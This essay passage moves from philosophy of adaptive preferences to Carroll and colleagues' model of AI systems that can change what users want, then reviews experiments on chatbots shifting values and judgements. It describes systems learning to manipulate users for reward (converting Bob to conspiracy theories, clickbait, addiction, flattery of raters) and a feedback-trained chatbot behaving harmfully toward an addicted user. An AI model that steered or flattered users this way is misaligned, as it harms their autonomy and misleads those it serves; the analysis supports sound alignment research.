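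But almost all preferences fit a person's circumstances to some degree, so that fit alone can't make a preference suspect. Most children who want to be footballers stop wanting it when they find out they aren't good enough, and few of them are worse off for it. Bruckner has defended adaptive preferences on these lines. He thinks that many are fully rational, and that whether one is good depends on whether the person endorses it on reflection. This test respects people's own judgement, but its results depend on what counts as reflection. A person can endorse circular preferences even after reflecting on them, and if her endorsement counts only when she knows everything relevant, nobody's endorsement counts. The test also offers little protection to someone whose upbringing shaped the standards she uses when she reflects.

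Serene Khader defends the people who have such preferences more than the preferences themselves. In her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she argues that it is usually a mistake to treat deprived women as lacking autonomy. A woman who eats less than her husband may have carefully weighed the alternatives and found them all worse. Khader reserves the label "adaptive preferences" for preferences that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, and that the person formed in bad conditions and would probably give up in better ones. Outsiders can't be sure which preferences these are, so Khader wants development workers to deliberate with the women concerned rather than overrule them.

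Her definition depends more on what is good for a person than on how the preference arose. *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) goes further and argues against the philosophical focus on adaptive preferences altogether. This is partly right, since a preference for going hungry is worrying whatever caused it. But when it is unclear whether a preference is bad for someone, knowing that she formed it because she had no choice is a good reason to look more closely.

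How a preference formed also affects what other people may conclude from it. Suppose Clara's eyesight had been perfect and the airlines had turned her down because they didn't hire women. She could still have come to love teaching deliberately and knowingly, and it would still be reasonable for her to stay in the job. But her contentment wouldn't justify the airlines' rule, and a manager who cited it as proof that the rule did no harm would be reasoning like the utilitarian in Elster's chapter.

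### What a fully informed person would want

In his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy". A person undergoing this process repeatedly brings to mind all the relevant available information about her options, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. No therapist tells her what to value. Brandt expected the process to weaken desires that came from false beliefs, the prejudices of parents or advertisers, a few atypical experiences, or early deprivation.

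Ines could apply Brandt's test to her view of pilots by spending time with them, sitting in a simulator, and picturing an approach at night as clearly as the delays and hotel breakfasts. If she then wanted to fly again, her loss of interest would have been irrational by Brandt's standard. If she stayed bored, she would have nothing to correct, even if she had first lost interest for a bad reason. The fox in the fable may likewise be right that the grapes are sour, although he decided they were because he couldn't reach them.

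The test depends only on how the information would affect a desire, and information can change desires without being a reason to change them. The letter that ended the bereaved woman's love of company was an example. Someone who pictured digestion vividly enough before every meal might stop wanting to eat with friends, but this wouldn't make her love of dinner parties irrational. By contrast, a deep childhood prejudice might survive any number of facts, and Brandt accepted that a desire nothing could change would count as rational. Peter Railton later proposed asking what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual, uninformed self to want. This solves the dinner party problem, since the informed version could lose her own desire for dinner parties and still want her actual self to want them, but it still assumes that one person could take in all the information.

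David Sobel questioned that assumption in 1994. He argued that to compare lives properly, the adviser would need to know what each is like from the inside, and some lives depend on not knowing the others. His example was an Amish life, which partly consists in having little experience of the alternatives. Someone who already knows the pleasures of city life can't find out what an Amish life is like just by moving to a farm. The adviser might live the lives one after another, forgetting each before starting the next. But then she would have to recall them all at the end, and her reactions might depend on what she was like by then. An adviser who had known far richer lives might even see her actual life as most people would see life after severe brain damage, and think it hardly worth living.

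In 1995 Connie Rosati went further, arguing that how a life strikes someone depends on her character, so no one can appreciate every life from a neutral point of view. A timid person can't fully feel the appeal of a daring life without becoming less timid. By the time the adviser could appreciate every life, her character would have changed so much that it is unclear why the original person should care about her opinion. This is close to Paul's difficulty about parenthood, except that here removing the person's ignorance would also remove the point of view from which the question arose.

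These objections are strong against using Brandt's test for a complete comparison of every possible life, but weaker against more modest uses. Ines only has to compare two jobs, and people who have done both can tell her a good deal. She doesn't have to change her character to find out how many nights pilots spend away from home. Once she knows such facts and only the feel of the two lives is left to compare, she is in the same position as Paul's prospective parents, and Brandt's test can't settle her choice.

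### Where the verdicts differ

| | Clara, who worked at it | Ines, whose interest faded |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for changing | Good, if she had an inkling of what teaching offers | None to assess |
| Later approval | Some support, from what she has learnt | The same |
| History | Acceptable | Suspect for Colburn, perhaps not for Christman |
| Full information | Depends on the facts about both jobs | The same |

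We can distinguish the two women by their reasons and histories, but not by later approval or full information, because by thirty they want the same things and know much the same facts. A good history doesn't guarantee a good preference, however. Suppose Clara gave up on flying partly because she believed that pilots hardly see their families, when in fact many short-haul pilots sleep at home most nights. If she would want to fly again once she took this in, her preference fails Brandt's test even if she formed it deliberately, while Ines's may pass by luck.

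Ines can't change her history, but she can treat it as a warning. Because she stopped wanting to fly within weeks of the eyesight test, she has more reason than Clara to check whether her low opinion of the job is correct. If it is, she can keep her preference despite how she came to have it.

The young Russian's wife could use the same method. Her husband lost his socialism as his inheritance came closer, which is the reverse of sour grapes, since he came to want what was about to be his. He is content with the change, but perhaps only because he has got used to the prospect of being rich. She could ask him to spend a month in the villages, learn how the peasants live, and then say whether he still wants to keep the land. If he did, she would know that ignorance wasn't the reason, though she might still think him wrong and refuse.

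## Which of a user's preferences an AI system should serve

Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant's designers have to decide in advance which request it should follow, much as the young Russian's wife had to choose between her husband's earlier and later wishes. They also face a problem the wife didn't, because the assistant can affect what Alice wants. If they train it to keep her satisfied, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well, which would leave her truly content but eating badly.

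In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use the example of Alice to introduce a mathematical model of AI systems whose users' preferences change.

### How a learning system gets its objective

Many AI systems are trained by reinforcement learning. At each step the system observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Training searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. For a video recommender, a step might be one recommendation, with a reward of 1 if the user clicks on it and 0 if she doesn't.

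Nobody can write a formula for a good chatbot answer, so designers usually ask people to compare pairs of answers. They use these comparisons to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

The standard mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process, which has a single reward function, so the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. This is reasonable for chess, where the value of a win doesn't change. But when the reward represents a person's satisfaction, using a single reward function amounts to assuming that her preferences never change.

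### A model in which the user changes

Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. Their model, which they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- **States** describe the situation outside the user, such as whether she has a job.
- **Cognitive states**, written θ, describe the user herself. They include anything that affects how she evaluates what the system does.
- **Actions** are the things the system can do.
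- **A transition function** gives the probability of each next state and next cognitive state, given the present ones and the system's action.
- **A family of reward functions**, one for each cognitive state, gives the score that the user would assign to any action in any situation if she were in that cognitive state.

The transition function lets the system's actions change the user. The family of reward functions lets her judge, in one cognitive state, what happens to her in another. For example, while Alice is worried about her health, she can give a low score to a future in which she happily eats burgers.

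The term "cognitive state" covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because the available methods for learning what people want can't cleanly separate them. A change of cognitive state may therefore be a fundamental change of preference, a derived one, or just tiredness.

A policy is optimal under a given set of preferences, θ, if it has the highest expected total score when we score every step by θ. If one policy is optimal under every θ the user could come to have, the system can follow it. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the case normatively ambiguous.

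### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example is Bob, whom an AI system can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and leaving him alone turns him back. His scores for each step are:

| | Leave him alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

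Bob currently wants the system never to show him conspiracy material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he became one, he would want the system always to show it to him, even if he later recovered. No policy is optimal under both sets of preferences, so the case is ambiguous.

Suppose the designers want Bob to be satisfied at each moment, so they score each step by his evaluation at that step. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 = 0, while leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone earns 30. Over n steps, the totals are 100n − 200 and 10n. With three or more steps, the highest-scoring policy is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

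This objective creates an influence incentive, which means that every optimal policy makes the user's evaluations develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. The definition also covers influence that is only a side effect of pursuing something else.

Everitt and colleagues' "hedonistic" agent scored the future in the same way, but here the system has an incentive to change its user instead of itself. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to get clicks have nearly this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

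Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result. They consider a user with two possible cognitive states, where one action changes her permanently and nothing happens by chance. Suppose the system can achieve a higher long-run average score per step by changing her than it can without changing her. Then, over enough steps, every policy that maximises moment-by-moment satisfaction changes her, because the loss from changing her is limited but the gain continues indefinitely. If changing her lowers the total score by 1,000 and then adds 2 at every later step, the gains make up for the loss after 500 steps.

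The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Bob, who recovers when the system leaves him alone, or to real people, whose preferences also change by chance. But comparing a limited loss with a lasting gain can still favour influence, as it does in Bob's case.

A system that maximises a user's moment-by-moment satisfaction can end up influencing her in ways she never wants. Suppose that in her ordinary state she rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0, and that influence puts her in a state where she rates them 25 and 20. She prefers being left alone in both states. But leaving her alone for three steps gives a total of only 15, while influencing her for two steps and then leaving her alone gives 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The total is higher only because the system has made her easier to please, which was also Pettigrew's worry about counting later satisfaction.

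A defender of the objective could reply that if these scores measure how well her life is going, she is better off with 45. But this requires a common scale for scores from different cognitive states, which clicks and ratings don't provide. The lack of such a scale was already a problem when Anne compared her utilities before and after motherhood.

Another reply is that if Bob truly dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his −100 must not be negative enough, since he should object more strongly the longer the change would last. Carroll and colleagues answer that Bob the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores to reverse the result, and the two could keep adjusting their scores in response to each other forever.

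### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and lies on the couch scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic and wants the trainer to nudge her, even on days when she is too tired to want it. She then scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100.

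The numbers are the same as Bob's, and her cognitive state changes in the same way. Many people would still want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. An objective that depends only on the model's mathematics has to treat the two cases alike, so it gets at least one of them wrong. Spohn made the same complaint about economists' models of preference change.

One remedy is to add the missing facts to the model, for example that conspiracy theories are mostly false and exercise is healthy. Bob may not have changed fundamentally, since he may always have wanted to know who runs the world and now has false beliefs about it. Carroll and colleagues agree that designers could judge his case by what he would want if his beliefs were correct, but doubt that designers could foresee and record every relevant fact for a system that affects people's hobbies, travel plans and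 politics.

Designers still have to choose an objective even if they treat the user's cognitive state as part of the world and keep a single reward function. The most natural such function scores each step by the user's evaluation at the time, which is the objective that led the system to convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove that, once designers have chosen an objective, they can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with a single reward function, but the rewriting doesn't help them choose.

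### Serving the preferences a user started with

The designers could instead score every step by the user's preferences at the start. This applies the present-preference rule at the moment the system records what she wants. A company does roughly this if it builds a reward model of a user's preferences and then trains an assistant to score well on it over long conversations.

If the system records Bob's preferences before he has seen any conspiracy theories, it will leave him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when it records them, the best policy is to keep showing him more. If he then happens to lose interest, the best policy is to draw him back in, whatever he now says, because under the recorded preferences each step of exposure still scores 200 points higher than leaving him alone. Holding a person to the preferences they had when the system recorded them is called lock-in.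 Recording Bob's preferences again every few months may not free him, because the system may have kept him a conspiracy theorist, in which case he would give the same answers.

Lock-in can be harmful even when the user's preferences seem harmless to others. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that serves his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, which he might have come to question without it.

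A system with a fixed standard can still have a reason to change the user, as Carroll and colleagues show with a version of Parfit's poet. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life and rate it −10 at every step.

The best policy by Derek's initial evaluation is to push him into poetry and keep him there. Living as a poet inevitably makes him dislike it. Over 100 steps, his evaluations at each step would add up to about −1,000, but the objective doesn't include them. The best policy would be the same even if he came to hate poetry a thousand times as much.

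Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, so a defender of the present-preference rule could say that he is getting what he wanted. The rule is still harder to accept for an assistant than for a person deciding alone. Someone who pursues such an ambition without help can give up when it makes them miserable, but Derek's assistant would keep encouraging him after he wanted to stop.

Designers can soften the objective by having the assistant replan at each step using the user's current preferences. It would motivate Derek only while he was ambitious and leave him alone once he was unhappy. But the assistant would still show Bob conspiracy theories for as long as he believed them.

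### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare these two objectives with six others. In the table, r(t, θ) is the score of what happens at step t, judged from cognitive state θ, and Σ sums the scores over all steps. The user's cognitive state is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θ_H at the end.

| Objective | What to maximise | Rationale | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(t, θₜ) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Favours making users easier to please |
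| Final reward | Σ r(t, θ_H) | People judge best in hindsight | Ignores any objections the user had before the system changed her |
| Initial reward | Σ r(t, θ₀) | A fixed standard should give no reason to change the user | Lock-in, and possibly misery |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ r(t, θ), averaged over the θ she would probably have at step t if the system did nothing | Users should be free to change as they would have anyway | Gives no credit for helping users to change for the better, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
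| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(t, θₜ), using only policies under which she changes just as she would if the system did nothing | Rules out influence altogether | Rules out good influence too, and may leave little to do |
| Myopic reward | r(t, θₜ) for the current step only | A system that ignores the future can't profit from changing the user | Some influence pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(t, θ*), for one chosen θ* | One evaluation is the correct one | Someone has to choose it |
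| ParetoUD | No single total. Every θ must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing, and no other such policy may be better by one θ and no worse by the rest | No self that the user could become has grounds for complaint | Often allows only doing nothing |

Final reward gives the system even more freedom to influence users than real-time reward does. If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories for a single step, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and, looking back, gives that step a reward of 100, so converting him is the best policy even over one step.

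The usual method of training chatbots resembles this objective, because people judge an answer after reading it. An answer can win their approval by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. The resemblance is rough because the raters are often not the people who later use the chatbot, so the incentive is mainly to influence the raters.

Privileged reward works well if the designers choose the right evaluation, but the model doesn't help them choose. They might aim for what the user would want if she were fully informed, but she may never be able to reach that point of view, as Sobel and Rosati argued about similar proposals.

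A weighted average of evaluations also falls under this heading if the weights are fixed. Suppose Bob's present evaluation has a weight of 0.6 and the conspiracy theorist's has a weight of 0.4. Each step of exposure scores (0.6 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = −20, and leaving him alone scores (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −100) = −34, so the system should convert him. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the scores are −40 and −23, so it should leave him alone. But with those weights, it would also leave Diana on her couch. Pettigrew's more flexible theory doesn't determine the weights either.

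Another of Carroll and colleagues' examples is a website that can show a user either ordinary news or clickbait, meaning headlines that promise more than the articles deliver. Clickbait gets a higher score at first, but it leaves her disillusioned with the site, and her later scores fall. If ordinary news counts as doing nothing, the best policies in the three cases are:

| Objective | Bob, not yet influenced | Derek, not yet a poet | Clickbait |
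|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Convert him | Push him until the last step | News |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Push him | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Leave him alone | Push him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Push him | Clickbait until she is disillusioned |
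| Privileged | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

Apart from privileged reward, which depends on the choice of θ*, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid a bad result in all three cases. They avoid it because the system does nothing under either objective, and it would also leave Diana on her couch.

### Why changing the planning horizon is not enough

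A system's planning horizon is the number of steps that count towards its total reward. A short horizon can prevent the system from influencing a user in two ways. If it takes ten steps to change a user's mind, a system that plans only five steps ahead can't learn to do so during training. And even if the system can change her mind sooner, too few steps may remain for the change to increase its total reward. For example, a system that maximized real-time reward would not influence Bob when its horizon was two steps.

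But a short horizon can also hide the harm that influence does. At a horizon of one step, the news site should always show clickbait to a user who still trusts it, because the user becomes disillusioned only later. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A longer horizon might remove the incentive for clickbait but make it worthwhile to get users addicted, which takes longer.

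There may not even be a single horizon at which influence starts or stops being worthwhile. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing earns 1 at every step. Influencing the user costs 10 at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each time. The totals are:

| Horizon | Influence | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 4 | 5 |
| 6 steps | 10 | 6 |
| 15 steps | 19 | 15 |
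| 16 steps | 15 | 16 |

Influence is therefore the best policy only at horizons from 6 to 15. A designer who tested the system at 5 and 20 steps would find no incentive to influence the user and might wrongly conclude that the system was also safe at 10. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence is best at every odd horizon and no others, though they don't expect such cases in practice.

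It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. That time depends on which videos the system will recommend next, so a system that appears to plan one step ahead may in effect plan further. Suppose engineers repeatedly deploy such a system, record how long people watch, and retrain it on the results. Each round improves the predictions for the latest policy, and the next policy chooses the videos with the longest predicted viewing time. If the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as one designed to plan for the whole session. In practice, poor predictions and changing conditions may prevent this, and Carroll and colleagues know of no study that measures how much.

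### Asking every possible self to agree

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that every evaluation the user could come to have rates the policy at least as highly as doing nothing. Pettigrew's test for nudges is similar, requiring roughly that people approve of a nudge both before and after it. ParetoUD never adds one self's scores to another's, so their scales don't need to match.

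ParetoUD can permit an AI system to influence a user. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the system could persuade them to do either. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but their present self and both possible future selves agree that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore persuade Taylor to take up either career. ParetoUD provides no basis for choosing between the two, so Taylor's profession would depend on an arbitrary choice by the system.

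Cases like Taylor's may be rare. Bob rates any exposure to conspiracy theories below being left alone, so the system must leave him alone. Diana would reject every nudge when tired, so the system may not nudge her either. Under the requirement, an objection from any cognitive state the system could bring about is enough to rule out an action, even if nobody wants the system to bring about that state. Suppose a tutoring program could teach a child to love reading, but a badly designed lesson could make him hate books. The way he would evaluate the lessons if he hated books counts too, so it could rule out the good lessons even if the program would never use the bad one.

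Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers can either let a system help only in ways that are unambiguously good, and risk its doing very little, or decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable. They take some comfort from the fact that people manage without a theory when they help friends whose preferences change. But a friend knows the person well and can notice when something is wrong, whereas designers have to choose one objective for many people they will never meet.

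### How much the model assumes

Both the definition of influence and the ParetoUD objective depend on knowing what would happen if the system did nothing, but it is often unclear what "doing nothing" means. Researchers who study social media have compared recommenders with a chronological feed, random recommendations, other recommenders and no platform at all. Whether a recommender made someone angry can depend on which comparison is used. She might be angrier after using the recommender than after using a chronological feed, but calmer than if she had no platform and spent the evening arguing with her family.

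Kanwal and Tran raise the more basic objection that no system that structures people's interactions is neutral, because any design makes some actions easier and others harder. Even a chatbot that stays silent when a distressed user asks for help may well affect her. Carroll and colleagues accept that the baseline is hard to define, but say this makes caution about influence even more important. Their advice is reasonable, but it doesn't give designers a baseline to use in ParetoUD.

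Another assumption is that the designers know every evaluation the user could come to have and how each of the system's actions would change her. Carroll and colleagues sketch a way to learn this from a large and varied group of people, provided that people in the same cognitive state evaluate things alike and change in the same ways. A system could then use data from existing conspiracy theorists to predict how Bob would feel if he became one. The data would also have to show how people like Bob respond to conspiracy theories, so someone would have to expose such people to the theories or find some who had already seen them.

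Asking people what they want can also change the answer. Kanwal and Tran point out that people often form a preference only when asked, and that the wording of the question can affect which preference they form. For example, people judge a medical treatment more favourably if they hear how many patients survive than if they hear how many die. The questions that designers use to record a user's preferences may therefore help to create them.

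Carroll and colleagues argue that assuming full knowledge strengthens their conclusion, because if designers who knew all this would still lack a satisfactory objective, more data won't provide one. They are right about the problem of choosing an objective, but their argument doesn't establish how often a real system, which knows much less about its users, would learn to influence them.

We can't learn that from the examples either. They show that each objective can fail, but the results depend on the numbers. If Bob the conspiracy theorist rated his favourite material 5 instead of 100, he would never be easier to satisfy than Bob is now, and a system maximising real-time reward would leave Bob as he is. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024), a talk about training a chatbot to get a thumbs-up from its users, provides some evidence that such failures occur outside toy examples.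 The chatbot had already had safety training, but after the new training it behaved harmfully in rare cases, including towards a user whose profile mentioned a methamphetamine addiction.

The model also leaves out much of what distinguished Clara from Ines. A user can directly score only the system's actions, not a change from one cognitive state to another. Alice can therefore object to burgers more easily than to the way the assistant changed her mind about them. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting users score such changes, which would bring higher-order preferences into the model. They would still have to decide which view of a change counts, since Alice might object to it beforehand and approve of it afterwards.

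### Work since 2024

Several later papers address which changes a system should follow. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral preferences change while an AI system is learning from their feedback, and argues that the system should follow some changes and ignore others, depending on what caused them. The system should use someone's later answers if they reflect a better-formed view, but arguably keep to her earlier ones if she has stopped considering all the information in front of her. The two kinds of change could look the same in a record of her answers, as Bob's and Diana's did in the model, so designers would need to find out why she changed. This approach works best for changes related to information or attention, and gives less guidance about someone who has thought equally hard both times and now wants something else.

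Kanwal and Tran reject the aim of avoiding influence. They point out that schools and public health campaigns deliberately shape what people want, and that few people think this is always wrong. They think designers should control how a user's preferences develop, so that the changes are coherent, well informed, free of manipulation, empowering, and acceptable to the user on reflection. These criteria cover more of what matters about a change than the eight objectives do.

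But the conditions can conflict. Bob might endorse his conspiracy theories on reflection even though they are false, and a system that corrected him against his will would be well informed but hardly empowering. Choosing between conditions then raises the same problem that Carroll and colleagues describe in choosing between evaluations. Kanwal and Tran also distinguish short-term wants from goals, identity and values. This distinction would help with Alice if she still valued her health while wanting a burger, but not if the assistant had changed what she valued.

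Both the original model and these replies mostly concern one user at a time. Carroll and colleagues suggested that the changing evaluations could also be a whole society's. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies how closely AI systems should follow a population's changing norms, and how the answer depends on who is connected to whom, how much people differ, and how their environment changes. At that scale, lock-in could affect people who have never used the system. If most people rely on assistants that repeat the norms of a few years ago, someone who has changed her mind may find it harder to persuade the rest.

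## How far AI systems change what their users want

The objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared can reward a system for changing its user, but only experiments with real people can show how much existing systems do so. Most of these experiments measure something other than what people want. After a long chat about food, for example, Alice might differ in any of four ways:

- She might think burgers are less harmful than she used to. This is a change of belief.
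- She might oppose a sugar tax she once supported. This is a change of attitude, meaning how favourably she regards something.
- She might give enjoyment more importance compared with health. This is a change in her value priorities.
- She might want a burger more than a salad, which is a change of preference.

Any of these can change without the others. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that talking to a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. But someone who stops believing that the moon landing was faked may still want the same things as before.

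To show a lasting change in fundamental preferences, an experiment would need a suitable comparison group and a follow-up long after people stopped using the system. It would also have to rule out that they had only learnt something. Each experiment below fails to meet at least one of these requirements.

### Values during a conversation and after it

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether a chatbot can shift people's values when nobody has told it to persuade them. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plan before they collected the data. In each of three rounds, 200 American adults read a request for advice posted on Reddit, wrote their own advice, and filled in a questionnaire about their values. All three requests set personal interests against obligations to other people. In one, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wanted to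 become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation.

In the second round, 150 participants discussed the request with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told the models to help people think without recommending anything or arguing for any value. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written text that set out the considerations already in the request. Nobody used AI in the first or third round.

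The questionnaire described people, and participants rated from 1 to 6 how much each person was like them. Rahman and colleagues took the average rating for personal values, such as achievement and independence, and subtracted the average for social values, such as tradition and care for others. Someone who averaged 4.0 on personal values and 4.4 on social values would score −0.4, which is about where participants started.

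After the conversations, this score had risen 0.43 more with ChatGPT than in the comparison group, 0.38 more with Claude and 0.31 more with Gemini. These differences, divided by the standard deviation of people's first scores, give effect sizes (d) of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37, comparable to those of exercises designed to change people's values. Most of the rise came from values about personal success, and participants didn't report caring much less about others.

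By the end of the third round, which took about six minutes, the differences from the comparison group were between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was significant. The gap closed mainly because scores fell in the groups that had talked to a chatbot, but also because the comparison group's score kept rising slightly. In this round, however, people who had talked to a chatbot began to vary less than the readers in how sharply they ranked some values above others, although they had not moved towards the same ranking.

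This is good evidence of a brief change in value priorities, but not of a lasting change in fundamental preferences. The result fits Dietrich and List's idea that preferences depend on which properties of the options are salient. The conversation may have drawn attention to personal success without changing how much people cared about it in general. Talking also took about four minutes longer than reading, so the extra time to think may explain some of the effect.

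A brief shift can still matter if someone makes a decision before it fades. If the musician asked a chatbot about the bank's offer and accepted it during the conversation, she could spend a year at the bank because of a shift that lasted a few minutes. The experiment can't show how likely this is, since participants were advising strangers and had nothing at stake.

### Moral judgements two weeks later

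Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report a much longer-lasting effect in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Their final sample was 53 people from the University of Hong Kong, 47 of whom also completed a follow-up. Participants rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting his relative despite her poor performance. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes.

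For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change the person's judgement without saying so. If the first rating was above 5, it brought up mitigating factors, such as pressure on the wrongdoer. If the rating was below 5, it brought up considerations such as the harm done. For the other four acts, which served as the comparison, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. The average ratings were:

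| | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The shifts towards leniency and strictness were both still significant after two weeks. Teng and colleagues also say the effects grew stronger over that time, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not significant.

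A more serious problem is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway. Someone whose settled opinion of the manager is 7 may give him an 8 one day, and will then probably rate him lower next time, whatever anyone says in between. The average for the unrelated chats can't show this movement, because high ratings that fall and low ratings that rise cancel out.

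Teng and colleagues therefore divided the comparison ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below 5. Neither group changed significantly straight after the chat, so the immediate effect of the persuasion looks real. But over the next two weeks the high comparison ratings fell too, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same, so the gap between them must have narrowed. Teng and colleagues don't report how much of it was left. Discussing an act for five minutes might also make people's judgements more moderate, whichever side the chatbot takes. A chatbot that tried to push high ratings higher would have tested this.

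Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, which is closer to a preference about what should happen to him. The chatbot had a small overall effect on these ratings at first, but the effect was gone at the two-week follow-up. However, people whom the chatbot had urged to be stricter wanted significantly more punishment at the follow-up, though not right after the chat.

Despite the title, the experiment measured judgements about particular acts, which can change while fundamental preferences stay the same. A woman may become more lenient towards the manager because the chatbot suggested that he was under pressure, even though she values fairness as much as ever. The researchers concluded that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants found the persuasive and unrelated chats equally likeable and convincing. But people can notice that someone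 is trying to change their mind and still like that person.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

An AI system can also influence people while helping them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant that suggested text arguing for one side. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that people with this assistant were twice as likely as those who wrote without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and were more likely to express the same opinion in a survey afterwards.

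Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, found a similar effect in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most participants didn't realise that the suggestions had influenced them, and as Rahman and colleagues note, warning people about the bias didn't reduce its effect. The suggestions changed attitudes more as autocomplete than as static text, so reading the arguments can't fully explain the effect.

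One possible explanation comes from *Reactive Writers* (2026), which found that people writing with AI spend less time recalling ideas and more time judging and developing the ones it offers. Someone who has never thought much about felons' voting rights may finish with a page of arguments for one side and conclude that she agrees with them. Like the choices between similar holidays, the writing may have given her an opinion where she had none. But these results come from surveys taken after the writing task, so we don't know whether she would still hold the opinion a month later.

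*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring preferences. In it, 336 people decided whether to change American defence spending, using either a neutral chatbot or one of two that framed the issue in terms of particular values. People who used the value-framed chatbots changed their budgets significantly more, although some whose own values clashed with the framing held more firmly to their original choice. Because participants chose while using the chatbot, the study shows influence on a decision in progress, and that influence could be as brief as the shift that Rahman and colleagues found.

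### Real money, and the same people months later

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up and the only measure involving real money. In one of its four preregistered experiments, 2,888 people had a text conversation and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which tried to persuade them to donate by giving facts about what donations achieve. Others talked to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. A control group chatted with an AI system about an unrelated topic.

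People who talked to Claude gave about 21p more than the control group, while those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more. Claude persuaded somewhat more people to donate than the canvassers did, but had a larger effect on how much donors gave.

About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people another £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second donation. If the first conversation had made people care much more about children in need, it should have raised the second donation too. A small lasting effect is still possible, because the estimated difference between the Claude and canvasser groups was 1.4p, with a margin of error of more than 3p.

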